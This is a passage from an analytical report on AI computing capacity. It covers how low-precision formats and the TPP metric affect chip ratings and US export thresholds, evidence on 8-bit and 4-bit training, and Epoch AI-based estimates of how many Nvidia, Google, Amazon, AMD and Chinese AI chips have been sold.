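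Epoch AI finds that 16-bit speed grew 36% a year across a broader set of chips, counting tensor cores separately. If that trend is comparable with Epoch's figure for overall machine learning performance, which grew 1.6× a year, ordinary 16-bit improvements account for about two-thirds of the growth on a logarithmic scale, and tensor cores and shorter number formats account for the other third.

### Total processing performance

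Total processing performance (TPP) multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits. The A100's TPP is about 5,000 whether one calculates it from 16-bit speed (312 × 16), 8-bit speed (624 × 8) or 4-bit speed (1,248 × 4), because the usual doubling of speed cancels the halving of the bits.

US export controls rely on total processing performance (TPP), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security defines in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The definition excludes sparsity and uses whichever format gives a chip its highest TPP. The main threshold is 4,800, which a chip reaches with 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The A100 is just above this threshold. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 is also covered if it has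 enough TPP per square millimetre of silicon, so a maker cannot avoid the rule simply by splitting a design into smaller chips.

TPP does not cancel the extra speed when a chip exceeds the usual doubling:

| Chip | TPP from 16-bit speed | Highest TPP | Format that sets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 16-bit |
| H100 | 15,800 | 15,800 | 16-bit or 8-bit |
| B200 | 40,000 | 40,000 | any |
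| B300 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 4-bit |
| Rubin | 64,000 | 140,000 | 8-bit or 4-bit |

From the V100 to Rubin, TPP grew 70-fold, or 1.57× a year, which is between the growth rates for 16-bit and 8-bit performance. Up to the B200, it matched 16-bit growth exactly. The two then diverged because Nvidia began to favour lower-precision formats in its designs.

The difference affects how US export rules apply. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened case-by-case review for exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000, subject to a limit on memory bandwidth and other conditions. The H200, which calculates at the same speed as the H100, qualifies, but Blackwell's flagships do not. In November the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricted exports to overseas data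 centers that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). If the combined figure is the sum of the chips' individual ratings, a data center reaches it with about 760 H100s, 300 B200s or 200 B300s. It takes a third fewer B300s than B200s solely because of the B300's 4-bit speed.

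### The B300 in Epoch AI's two datasets

Epoch AI uses both approaches. Its sales database counts capacity in H100e, so the B200 and the B300 rate equally, at about 2.5 each. Its analysis of what buyers get for their money uses TPP, by which the B300 is 1.5 times as powerful as the B200.

One of the analysis's comparisons confirms that the B300's score comes from its 4-bit rating. Epoch AI puts the GB300, the rack version of the B300, at roughly 200 times the performance of the P100. The P100's 16-bit speed of 21.2 trillion FLOP/s gives it a TPP of about 340. The B300's TPP is 177 times that at its 4-bit speed, but only 118 times at its 8-bit speed.

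Epoch AI estimates that the GB300 provides 32% more TPP per dollar than the GB200. Since its TPP is 50% higher, its price must be about 13% higher. At 8 bits the GB300 is no faster than the GB200, so it provides about 12% less performance per dollar. Buyers may still prefer it for its larger memory.

The choice also affects how much chips appear to have improved during 2025. Epoch AI's spending estimates include no GB300s in the first quarter. By the fourth quarter, they show $32 billion spent on GB300s and $15.5 billion on GB200s. At the implied prices, GB300s made up about 65% of the Blackwell chips sold that quarter. The average Blackwell chip's TPP therefore rose 32% over the year, while its H100e rating stayed the same. Rating the GB300 by its 8-bit speed would also lower the measured performance per dollar of all AI chips sold in the fourth quarter by about 18%.

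### Training in 8 bits

A rating in a short format is of little use if models trained in that format turn out worse. To check, researchers train the same model in a short format and in BF16, then compare the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Differences of 1% or less can matter because developers spend heavily to reduce loss.

The usefulness of 8-bit training was still in doubt in 2024. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) noted that simply switching to FP8 made training unstable and that stabilising it required extra techniques. FP8 was therefore useful only if it still saved money despite these complications.

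That December, DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, on 14.8 trillion tokens, with most of the matrix multiplication in FP8. In comparisons on smaller models, the FP8 loss stayed within 0.25% of the BF16 loss. More recently, Nvidia trained two 8-billion-parameter models in several formats and found that the 8-bit loss curves closely matched BF16, while the NVFP4 curves were slightly higher. For training, then, measuring chips by their 8-bit performance captures a real gain over 16 bits.

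### Training in 4 bits

Every successful large training run keeps some values in more than 4 bits. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, Nvidia used FP4 for the matrix multiplications in most linear layers, which hold the bulk of a model's parameters. It kept 16% of the linear layers in BF16, along with the attention calculation and some other parts. The optimiser, which updates the parameters, kept a 32-bit master copy of them.

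Nvidia took three further steps to protect accuracy in the remaining multiplications. Before some of these multiplications, it applied a Hadamard transform, a reversible mixing of the numbers that spreads each outlier over its neighbours. It also rounded gradients, which the optimiser uses to adjust each parameter, randomly up or down. If the nearest available values are 0 and 0.5, a gradient of 0.1 would normally always round to zero and have no effect, but rounding it up one time in five keeps the average at 0.1. Finally, Nvidia scaled parameters in square blocks, so that the forward and backward calculations used the same rounded values.

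Later work has refined this recipe. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) added a correction for outliers that cut the loss gap of a small model from 0.94% to 0.59%. A parameter near the boundary between two FP4 values can flip back and forth even when its master copy barely changes, so Wang and colleagues at AMD periodically moved such parameters to the nearest FP4 value. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) compared ten 4-bit variants on one model, and *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) combined the best parts of several recipes. The largest run is Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). Some of the models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters (the active ones) for each token.

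| Source | Parameters | Tokens | Format | Loss above baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | NVFP4 | just over 1.5% (against FP8) |
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 8 billion | 1 trillion | NVFP4; MXFP4 | 1.5%; 2.5% |
| *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* | 1.3 billion | 60 billion | NVFP4 | 0.59% |
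| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion (55 billion active) | 20 trillion | NVFP4 | below 0.4% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | NVFP4 | below 1.2% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion (3 billion active) | 1 trillion | NVFP4 | below 0.81% |
| *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* | 8 billion | 160 billion | NVFP4; MXFP4 | 0.9–2.9%; 2.1–6.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | 20 billion | 2.1 billion | MXFP4 | 0.2% |

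The last row has the smallest gap but is the weakest evidence for 4-bit training. AMD's run of 16,128 steps covered only 2.1 billion tokens and simulated MXFP4 on older chips. Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker recipes often looked better early on. When they put every linear layer of the 8-billion-parameter model in NVFP4, training went normally for 300 billion tokens and then diverged, meaning the loss rose out of control.

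The Nemotron 3 Ultra result is the most relevant to leading developers, but Nvidia measured it indirectly because a second 20-trillion-token run in BF16 would have been very expensive. Nvidia took copies of the model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, switched them to BF16 and trained each on 74 billion more tokens. This shows how much loss the model could quickly recover. A model trained in BF16 from the start might have gained more. Training diverged at one point, but FP4 was probably not the cause, because the BF16 copy diverged too.

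A model with a higher loss does not always perform noticeably worse. Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 62.62% for its FP8 counterpart. It did better on average in mathematics and worse in coding (56.7% against 59.5%), though Nvidia suspects the coding difference is partly noise.

Two scaling laws, formulas that predict loss from a model's size and training data, suggest where 4-bit training should work best. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, proposed that training in lower precision acts like reducing the number of parameters. If so, a developer can make up for lower precision by training a larger model, which may be the best use of a fixed budget. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) adds that at low precision, training on more than a certain amount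 of data makes a model worse. That amount is higher for larger models and smaller blocks.

The Nvidia runs are broadly consistent with this. The 12-billion-parameter model was trained on over 800 tokens per parameter, while Nemotron 3 Ultra was trained on 36 (about 360 per active parameter) and had a much smaller gap. The comparison is only suggestive because the training recipes and measurement methods also differed.

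### What the 4-bit rating is worth in training

The layers that stay in BF16 take a disproportionate share of the time. Suppose that 15% of the arithmetic in the linear layers runs in BF16 and 85% in FP4, at the B200's fourfold speed. The work takes 0.15 + 0.85 ÷ 4 = 0.36 of the BF16 time, a speedup of 2.8× instead of 4×. On a B300, the speedup is 3.4× instead of 6×. The B300 is therefore 24% faster than the B200 in this work, about half the 50% difference in their TPP. Running the sensitive layers in 8 bits, which Nvidia considers an option, would raise the B300's advantage to 33%.

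Eight-bit training is already about twice as fast as BF16, so by the same calculation, the gain from moving from 8 bits to 4 on a B200 is only about 1.4×. Any extra tokens needed to make up for the higher loss reduce that gain further. Nvidia found that its 8-billion-parameter model needed 36% more tokens in MXFP4 to match the loss it reached in NVFP4, which alone would cancel nearly all of the 1.4× gain.

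Training in NVFP4 also results in a higher loss than training in 8 bits. The 36% more tokens reduced the loss by about one percentage point. At that rate, closing a gap of 1.5% would take roughly 60% more tokens and make 4-bit training on a B200 slower than 8-bit training to the same loss. Closing a gap of 0.3% to 0.4% would take about 10% more, leaving a gain of around 1.25×. This rate comes from one small model and could be quite different for large ones. Still, the calculation explains why differences of a few tenths of a percent between recipes get so much attention. Developers can also close part of the gap by switching to a higher-precision format for the last stage of training.

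Training does gain from 4-bit arithmetic, but much less than the datasheet implies. 8-bit speed is currently the better measure for comparing chips' contributions to training, though it slightly understates the contribution of chips like the B300.

### The formats developers use

Epoch AI thinks major laboratories now widely train in 8 bits, but the public evidence is patchy because the leading American companies disclose little about how they train their models. Besides DeepSeek-V3, the Kempner Institute's *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats* names Meta's Llama 4 and Cohere's Command A as models reportedly trained in FP8. Of those who have published, Nvidia has gone furthest with 4-bit training. It sells the chips, so it has an interest in showing that their fastest mode is usable.

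Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) found that FP16 and BF16 were each used in half of new models by about the third year and became the default within five. The paper projected from this pattern that FP8 would become standard around 2028, possibly followed by 4-bit training.

Developers have adopted 4-bit formats sooner for inference (running finished models) than for training. A finished model needs no gradients, and a developer can test the 4-bit version before releasing it. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) lists 4-bit NVFP4 versions of both models alongside the 16-bit BF16 ones. But Kumar and colleagues found that simply rounding a finished model does more damage the more data it was trained on, until additional data makes the rounded model worse.

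According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek avoids this by rounding the experts' parameters to MXFP4 during the later stages of training, so that the model can adapt. It then uses the 4-bit parameters directly when running the model. During training, however, the chip converts them back to FP8 before multiplying, so the 4-bit parameters save memory but don't use the chip's 4-bit speed. US export rules also make this distinction, since they count a multiplication by the bit length of its longer input. A model with 4-bit parameters is therefore weak evidence that its developer benefits from a chip's rated 4-bit speed.

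A single job can also use more than one format. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers and then learns from their scores. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* reports that a model that learned in NVFP4 and generated answers in FP8 performed within 2% of a full-precision version.

### How much room is left

Epoch AI wrote in November 2026 that developers had captured most of the easy gains from lower precision by 2025, with "little or no room to shrink further." Going from 16 bits to 4 took two halvings. One more would leave 2 bits, which can represent only four values, and another would leave a single bit. The training experiments also support Epoch AI's claim, because even at 4 bits, training large models has required keeping some layers in a longer format.

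The measured gain has still continued to grow. The B200 is 4 times as fast at 4 bits, its shortest format, as it is at 16 bits. The ratio is 6 for the B300 and nearly 9 for Rubin, whose shortest formats are also 4 bits. Nvidia raised the ratio by devoting more of each chip to short formats. The ratio could probably rise further, since a 4-bit multiplier needs only about a sixteenth of the circuitry of a 16-bit one. But 16 would be a generous upper limit, because the wiring and the circuits that add up the products do not shrink as quickly.

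Developers' use of short formats has also lagged behind Nvidia's hardware. Nvidia listed Blackwell's 4-bit speed in its specification sheets in 2024 but didn't publish its first training run of 20 trillion tokens in NVFP4 until 2026. If other developers follow, chips already in data centers will do more useful work with no change in their ratings. Epoch AI's statement is therefore more convincing about the number of bits than about the speed developers can still gain from short formats.

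## How the number of chips is estimated from revenue, disclosures and supply

Total computing capacity depends on how many chips exist as well as how fast each one is. Chipmakers report revenue every quarter, usually for a whole division, but only occasionally disclose a chip count, in a keynote or an earnings call. Outsiders therefore infer counts from revenue, production costs or manufacturing capacity. The most detailed public estimates come from the sales database behind the H100e figures above. It covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon, and Epoch AI thinks all other designers together account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power.

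### Nvidia's revenue divided by price

Epoch AI starts with the "compute" part of Nvidia's data-center revenue, which excludes gaming chips and networking equipment. This figure includes a little revenue from software and cloud rental, which Epoch AI removes by assuming that hardware makes up 95% to 99% of the figure. Compute revenue grew from about $11 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023 to $102 billion two years later.

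The next step is to split each quarter's revenue among chip models. Nvidia publishes no regular breakdown, but its executives sometimes give figures on earnings calls. They said, for example, that Blackwell brought in $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025 and nearly 70% of compute revenue in the next quarter. Epoch AI treats the H100 and H200 as one product and the B100 and B200 as another, and it assumes no sales of cheaper data-center cards such as the L40.

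Finally, Epoch AI divides each model's revenue by an estimated price.

| Chip | Assumed price |
|---|---|
| A100 | $10,000–15,000 |
| H100 and H200, 2023 | $27,000–35,000 |
| H100 and H200, 2025 | $22,000–30,000 |
| H20, 2025 | $10,000–13,000 |
| B200 | $33,000–42,000 |
| B300 | $38,000–49,000 |

The price per chip is the weakest part of the estimate. For Hopper, the best evidence is a remark by Jensen Huang that Nvidia had earned $100 billion from 4 million chips, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI attributes $126 billion of Nvidia's revenue to Hopper, which would mean more than $30,000 each, so it chose prices between the two for most years.

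For Blackwell, analysts mostly quote the price of a whole NVL72 rack. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, estimates $3.2–3.5 million, or $44,000–49,000 per chip, while the bank HSBC's estimate works out to $36,000 per chip. Some of that money pays for networking, which Nvidia reports separately, and some goes to other companies that assemble servers. Epoch AI concludes that Nvidia's compute revenue per B200 is probably $35,000–40,000, but widens the range to $33,000–42,000, an adjustment it calls "somewhat unprincipled".

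### The quarter to October 2025 in numbers

Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%* gives Nvidia's compute revenue as $43.03 billion for the quarter ending October 26, 2025. If 97% of that was hardware, hardware revenue was $41.7 billion. VectorShift's summary of the earnings call puts Hopper revenue at about $2 billion and H20 revenue at about $50 million. Subtracting both leaves $39.7 billion for Blackwell. Epoch AI assigns two-thirds of Blackwell revenue in that quarter to the B300.

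| Model | Revenue (billions) | Chips at the highest price | Chips at the middle price | Chips at the lowest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | $26.5 | 540,000 | 613,000 | 696,000 |
| B200 | $13.2 | 315,000 | 355,000 | 401,000 |
| H100 and H200 | $2.0 | 67,000 | 78,000 | 91,000 |
| H20 | $0.05 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Total | $41.7 | 926,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,193,000 |

The middle price is the geometric mean of the range. This rough calculation comes very close to the full model, which draws prices at random from a distribution thousands of times. Epoch AI lists 180,000 B300s, 97,000 B200s and 23,000 Hoppers for October 1 to 26. It assumes a constant rate of sales within a quarter, so the figures for the full 13 weeks are 630,000, 338,000 and 82,000, which again total 1.05 million.

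Price uncertainty alone changes the total by almost 30% from one end of the range to the other. The split between B200s and B300s matters much less because their prices are similar. If the B300 had earned half of Blackwell's revenue instead of two-thirds, the number of Blackwell chips would be only 2.5% higher.

### Nvidia's own count

In October 2025 Huang gave shipment figures that offered outsiders a rare chance to check their estimates. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Dismisses AI Bubble Concerns, Reportedly Projects $500B in GPU Sales* (2025) reports that he put Hopper shipments at 4 million and Blackwell shipments at 6 million. CRN's *7 Big Nvidia Products, Partnerships And Takeaways From GTC DC 2025* (2025) adds that the figures exclude China. The Blackwell figure is in dies, two to a package, so it amounts to 3 million packages.

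| | Nvidia's count | Epoch AI's model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100 and H200) | 4 million | 4.3 million | +8% |
| Blackwell packages | 3 million | 2.54 million | −15% |

The Hopper result is less reassuring than it looks, because Epoch AI partly fitted its Hopper count to the Nvidia figure that was supposed to test it. In January 2026 Epoch AI fixed a bug that had made its code use higher Nvidia prices than intended. The corrected model gave a higher Hopper count than Nvidia had disclosed, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, which brought the total almost back to where it had started.

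Blackwell is the better test, and Epoch AI's estimate for it is too low by more than the stated uncertainty allows. Adding up the top of the 90% interval for every Blackwell chip type in every quarter gives 2.97 million, still slightly below Nvidia's figure of 3 million. The true number is very unlikely to be at the top of the range in every quarter, so the model probably has a systematic error.

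Epoch AI suggests several reasons its count of Blackwell chips may be too low. It may have credited some Blackwell revenue to Hopper, though Nvidia's comments on that split were fairly specific. It priced all Blackwells as if they were in racks, although B100s and chips on eight-chip boards cost less. It may have assumed too many B300s, which are more expensive, or set all its Blackwell prices too high. Rounding is not a good explanation for the gap, because 2.54 million packages would be about 5.1 million dies, and a chief executive is unlikely to round that up to 6 million.

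The model assigns about $100 billion of revenue to Blackwell. Divided among 3 million chips, that is about $33,000 each, which is at the very bottom of the assumed price range for the B200 and well below the range for the B300. The simplest explanation for the gap is therefore that actual prices were lower than assumed, but the assumed prices would have to be quite far off to account for all of it alone.

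The effect on capacity depends on which explanation is right. If all 3 million Blackwells ran at the speed of rack-mounted B200s, replacing the model's counts with Nvidia's would raise the combined capacity of Hopper and Blackwell by 8%, from 10.7 to 11.6 million H100 equivalents. The number of chips would rise by only 2%, because Nvidia's count of Hoppers is lower, so most of the increase would come from higher average performance per chip. If half of the Blackwells were on eight-chip boards, where they run about 10% slower, capacity would rise by about 4.5% instead.

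Nvidia's other counts are harder to use. In March 2025, Manufacturing Dive reported, citing Huang's slides, that Nvidia had sold more than 3.6 million Blackwell GPUs that year to the four largest American cloud companies. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had shipped about 720,000 Blackwell packages, or 1.4 million dies, to all customers by the end of that month. Huang's figure must have included undelivered orders.

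In May 2025 Nvidia told investors that major cloud companies were each deploying nearly 1,000 NVL72 racks a week, according to Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Scaling the Silicon*. At that rate, four companies would have received 3.7 million chips in 13 weeks, more than Nvidia later counted for the whole period to October. Epoch AI reads the 1,000 racks as the combined total, which would still be about 940,000 chips a quarter, compared with the 650,000 Blackwells in its estimate for the second quarter of 2025. A weekly peak is weak evidence of a quarter's total, but the gap is another hint that the model undercounts Blackwell.

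### Google's TPUs

Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished chips and orders their manufacture from TSMC. To estimate Google's spending on TPUs, Epoch AI starts with Broadcom's AI semiconductor revenue, then subtracts sales of networking products and an estimate of what other customers, such as Meta, paid for their own chips. The result is $7–7.5 billion in 2024 and roughly $12 billion in 2025.

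Epoch AI estimates the price of a TPU by adding up what it costs to make (silicon, memory, packaging and other parts) and dividing by one minus Broadcom's profit margin. The estimate is sensitive to this margin, which Epoch AI puts between 50% and 65%. A TPU v6e that costs $1,750 to make would sell for $3,500 at a 50% margin and $5,000 at a 65% margin, so the same spending would buy 43% more chips at the lower margin.

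Epoch AI uses Broadcom's AI revenue to estimate how many TPUs Google receives. Broadcom forecast $10.7 billion of AI revenue for its quarter from February to April 2026 and expected networking to make up about 40%. That leaves $6.42 billion for custom chips, of which Epoch AI assigns 85%, or $5.46 billion, to Google. After adjusting for calendar quarters, Epoch AI estimates that Google received 441,000 TPUs in the first quarter of 2026, with a 90% interval from 261,000 to 628,000.

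Google's choice of models matters more than Nvidia's, because TPU prices differ so much. At Epoch AI's median prices, $1 billion buys any of the following:

| Model | Price | Chips | Capacity (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e | $2,700 | 370,000 | 74,000 |
| TPU v6e | $4,100 | 244,000 | 226,000 |
| TPU v7 | $12,000 | 83,000 | 194,000 |

Mistaking v6e sales for v7 sales would cut the estimated chip count by two-thirds but estimated capacity by only 14%. Mistaking v5e sales for v6e sales would cut the estimated count by a third and triple estimated capacity. Outside estimates of the v7's price range from $8,000 to $13,000.

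### Amazon, AMD and the Chinese makers

Until early 2026, Epoch AI estimated the number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from the size of the data centers that house them. Its estimate was 2.5 million, and it was relatively confident that the total exceeded 2 million. In its February earnings release, Amazon wrote that Trainium2 had "1.4 million chips landed". Epoch AI cut its estimate to 1.4 million, which removed about 0.74 million H100 equivalents, or roughly 4% of the capacity it had counted worldwide. "Landed" could mean delivered or already running, and Epoch AI suggests an error of perhaps 10% either way.

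The number of older Amazon chips is much less certain. Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 ranges from 200,000 to 1 million Trainium1 and Inferentia chips. Each provides about 0.19 H100e, so the 800,000-chip range amounts to only about 150,000 H100e.

AMD disclosed that its Instinct AI chips brought in more than $5 billion of revenue in 2024, but it usually reports their revenue together with that of its server processors. Epoch AI therefore estimates the Instinct share, which was 40% to 53% of data-center revenue in the third quarter of 2025 by its estimate. It then divides Instinct revenue by chip price, as it does for Nvidia.

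For Huawei, Epoch AI doesn't build a revenue model and relies on other analysts' counts. They disagree about 2025:

- SemiAnalysis projected 152,000 of the Ascend 910B and 653,000 of the more powerful 910C.
- The brokerage Bernstein estimated 350,000 of each.
- The US Commerce Department gave a total of 200,000, possibly counting only chips made entirely in China.

Epoch AI settled on chip counts of 200,000 and 600,000, mainly because SemiAnalysis explains its figures in more detail. Epoch AI converts these counts to 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. That interval looks too narrow, because Bernstein's counts come to about 390,000 H100e at the same speeds per chip, even though Bernstein's total number of chips is only an eighth lower than Epoch AI's.

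Cambricon, a smaller Chinese maker, is the exception that publishes how many chips it sells. Its annual report lists 117,436 units sold in 2025. Epoch AI subtracts about 7,200 small chips for other devices, which leaves about 110,000 Siyuan 590 accelerators. The chip's speed is less certain than the count. Epoch AI rates it at 0.26 H100e from a reported 8-bit speed, but doubling the 16-bit speed in another report would give 0.35.

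### How reliable the counts are

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90% intervals that mostly run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to 1.5 times it. Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia estimates and least confident in its Amazon estimates, because the Amazon figures rest on indirect evidence. The table ranks the main makers by how well the evidence supports the number of chips. Trainium2 belongs near the top because Amazon has now published a total, so its count no longer depends on indirect evidence. Quarterly figures are for the third quarter of 2025.

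| Maker | Basis | Example | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Reported revenue and price, plus a disclosed count | B300 | 541,000 | 461,000–638,000 |
| Amazon | Disclosed count | Trainium2, total to end of 2025 | 1.4 million | roughly ±10% |
| Google | Broadcom's revenue, production cost and margin | TPU v6e | 729,000 | 563,000–921,000 |
| Google | Same | TPU v7 | 51,000 | 24,000–78,000 |
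| AMD | Estimated share of revenue, and price | MI300X | 46,000 | 28,000–67,000 |
| Huawei | Other analysts' counts | Ascend 910C | 150,000 | 125,000–175,000 |

Epoch AI chose Amazon's ±10% as a rough allowance rather than calculating it. Huawei's interval is narrower than Google's only because Epoch AI had no revenue model to generate one, and Epoch AI warns readers not to take Huawei's interval literally. The intervals cover uncertainty in the inputs, such as prices, but not the chance that the method is wrong. Company disclosures have allowed two good tests of Epoch AI's recent estimates, which showed that its Blackwell count was 15% too low and its Trainium2 count nearly 80% too high. The intervals should therefore be wider for makers that have never disclosed a count.

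### Counts from analyst firms

The semiconductor analyst TechInsights estimated that Nvidia shipped 3.76 million data-center GPUs in 2023, according to Data Center Dynamics (2024). Epoch AI's figures for the A100, H100 and their Chinese variants add up to only 1.29 million for that year. Most of the difference is probably cheaper cards. TechInsights' revenue figure of $36.2 billion, reported in Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA's GPU shipment volume last year was exposed* (2024), works out to about $9,600 per GPU, less than Epoch AI's lowest price for an A100.

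But cheap cards can't fully explain the difference between the two estimates. At Epoch AI's middle prices, its 1.29 million flagship chips would account for about $34 billion of that revenue. The other 2.5 million GPUs would then have sold for about $800 each, which is implausibly low for data-center hardware. TechInsights must have assumed fewer flagship chips or lower prices for them.

Omdia, another analyst firm, estimated that Amazon deployed 1.3 million Trainium and Inferentia chips in 2024. Epoch AI took the upper end of its range for Amazon's older chip models from this count, which also includes weak chips.

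Including low-end chips in a count has little effect on an estimate of total capacity, because those chips are slow, but it distorts the split between quantity and speed much more. TechInsights' count of Nvidia chips for 2023 is about three times Epoch AI's, so dividing Epoch AI's capacity estimate by TechInsights' count would make the average chip look about a third as fast as using Epoch AI's own count.

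### Packaging wafers and package size

Manufacturing capacity offers a check that does not depend on prices. Nearly all leading AI chips go through a TSMC process called CoWoS, which mounts the compute dies and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) side by side on a thin base called an interposer. TSMC makes these bases on round wafers 300 millimetres across, so the number of wafers it can process limits the number of chips:

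chips = packaging wafers × packages per wafer × yield

Yield is the fraction of packages that work. The number of packages per wafer depends on their size. SemiAnalysis describes an H100 package as holding one 814-square-millimetre die and six memory sites, one of which contains only dummy silicon on the 80-gigabyte version. A B200 has two dies close to the maximum size and eight memory stacks, according to TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025). Epoch AI allows 11 × 11 millimetres for each stack. It also excludes the outer 3 millimetres of the wafer, which leaves about 67,900 square millimetres to use.

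| | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute dies (mm²) | 814 | about 1,630 |
| Memory sites (mm²) | 726 | 968 |
| Total (mm²) | 1,540 | about 2,600 |
| Most packages per wafer | 44 | 26 |
| Capacity per wafer (H100e) | 44 | 66 |

These are upper limits, since real packages need gaps between components and rectangles don't fill a round wafer. Larger packages waste more space at the wafer's edge, so the B200 probably does somewhat worse than the table implies. SemiAnalysis notes that larger pieces of silicon are harder to handle, which lowers yields. To accommodate Blackwell's size, TSMC used a newer version of the process, CoWoS-L, which replaces the single silicon base with an organic one containing small silicon bridges.

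A packaging plant that switches every wafer from H100s to B200s would therefore produce about 40% fewer chips but about 50% more computing capacity. By the logarithmic rule, the number of chips accounts for roughly −130% of that growth and performance per chip for 230%. If dies are counted instead of chips, the number produced rises by 18% and accounts for about 42% of the growth. The number of chips and performance per chip can still both rise, but only if TSMC adds packaging capacity fast enough.

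TSMC's packaging capacity rose from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later, according to industry reports collected by Epoch AI. Further growth in package size is less certain. TrendForce's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026) reports that Nvidia's next update will probably keep two dies rather than move to the rumoured four. If so, the next jump in performance per chip will not come from a larger package.

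### Whether the counts fit the supply

Epoch AI converts its sales estimates into numbers of packaging wafers, allowing about eight weeks between packaging and sale. It estimates that Nvidia used 187,000 wafers in 2024 and 377,000 in 2025. JP Morgan independently estimated 192,000 for 2024, which gives Epoch AI's figure some support, but the bank has not published its method.

The check rules out large errors better than small ones. In 2025 the four main American designers used about 87% of a total supply of roughly 640,000 wafers, leaving about 80,000 unaccounted for. The 460,000 Blackwells missing from Epoch AI's model would need 35,000 wafers even if each wafer yielded only 13 packages, half the theoretical maximum. The unaccounted-for wafers could cover them, provided that TSMC packaged most of them after March 2025, because the four designers had used 98% to 99% of the supply in the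 two quarters through March.

Supply-based estimates also count chips that nobody has bought. Reuters reported that Nvidia held about 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025, which is more than the Blackwell gap. Nvidia had also written off $1.9 billion of H20s after the United States blocked their export in April 2025. Epoch AI divides that write-off by its estimate of the production cost per chip and gets 600,000 to 700,000 chips. Independent reports give the same number, which is good evidence for Epoch AI's cost estimates.

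The supply of memory also limits how many chips can be made. The table shows how many chips 1 million gigabytes of HBM could equip. The figure for Rubin's memory comes from slides by Nvidia (2025).

| Chip | HBM per chip (gigabytes) | Chips | Capacity (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 | 12,500 | 12,500 |
| H200 | 141 | 7,100 | 7,100 |
| B200 | 192 | 5,200 | 13,200 |
| B300 | 288 | 3,500 | 8,800 |
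| Rubin | 288 | 3,500 | 30,700 |

By late 2025 memory had become the tighter limit, with the same four designers using 97% of the world's supply by value in the fourth quarter. Replacing B200s with B300s therefore meant a third fewer chips and a third less 8-bit capacity from the same amount of memory. Rubin provides far more 8-bit capacity per gigabyte because its 8-bit speed is much higher, but it uses a newer generation of memory, HBM4, so makers cannot simply divert the old supply to it.

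AI chips used only about 10% of the world's advanced silicon wafers in 2025. When Nvidia doubled the number of dies per package, fewer chips could be made, mainly because each one needed more packaging area and memory.

### New disclosures in 2026

Nvidia's latest results make price estimates more important. Nvidia reported data-center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, up 110% from a year earlier. Of that, $20 billion came from systems built around Rubin chips (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). These systems also include Nvidia's Vera processors and other equipment.

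In October 2025, Huang forecast that Nvidia would ship 20 million Blackwell and Rubin GPUs by the end of 2026, for $500 billion. If he was counting dies, as he did for Blackwell, that is 10 million packages at a rough price of $50,000 each. At that price, $20 billion would correspond to 400,000 Rubin chips, or 3.5 million H100e. At $70,000, it would be 290,000 chips, or 2.5 million H100e. Uncertainty about the price can change the estimate for one quarter by 1 million H100e, which is nearly the capacity of all the Blackwells missing from Epoch AI's count through October 2025.

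The mix of models will also be harder to estimate while Nvidia is selling two generations at once. In April, TrendForce's *Rubin Faces Delays; Blackwell to Drive 70%+ of NVIDIA High-End GPU Shipments* (2026) raised Blackwell's expected share of Nvidia's high-end shipments in 2026 from 61% to 71%. A Rubin chip has 3.5 times the 8-bit speed of a Blackwell chip, so a modest error in that share would noticeably change the estimated average performance per chip.

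## What sales estimates show year by year

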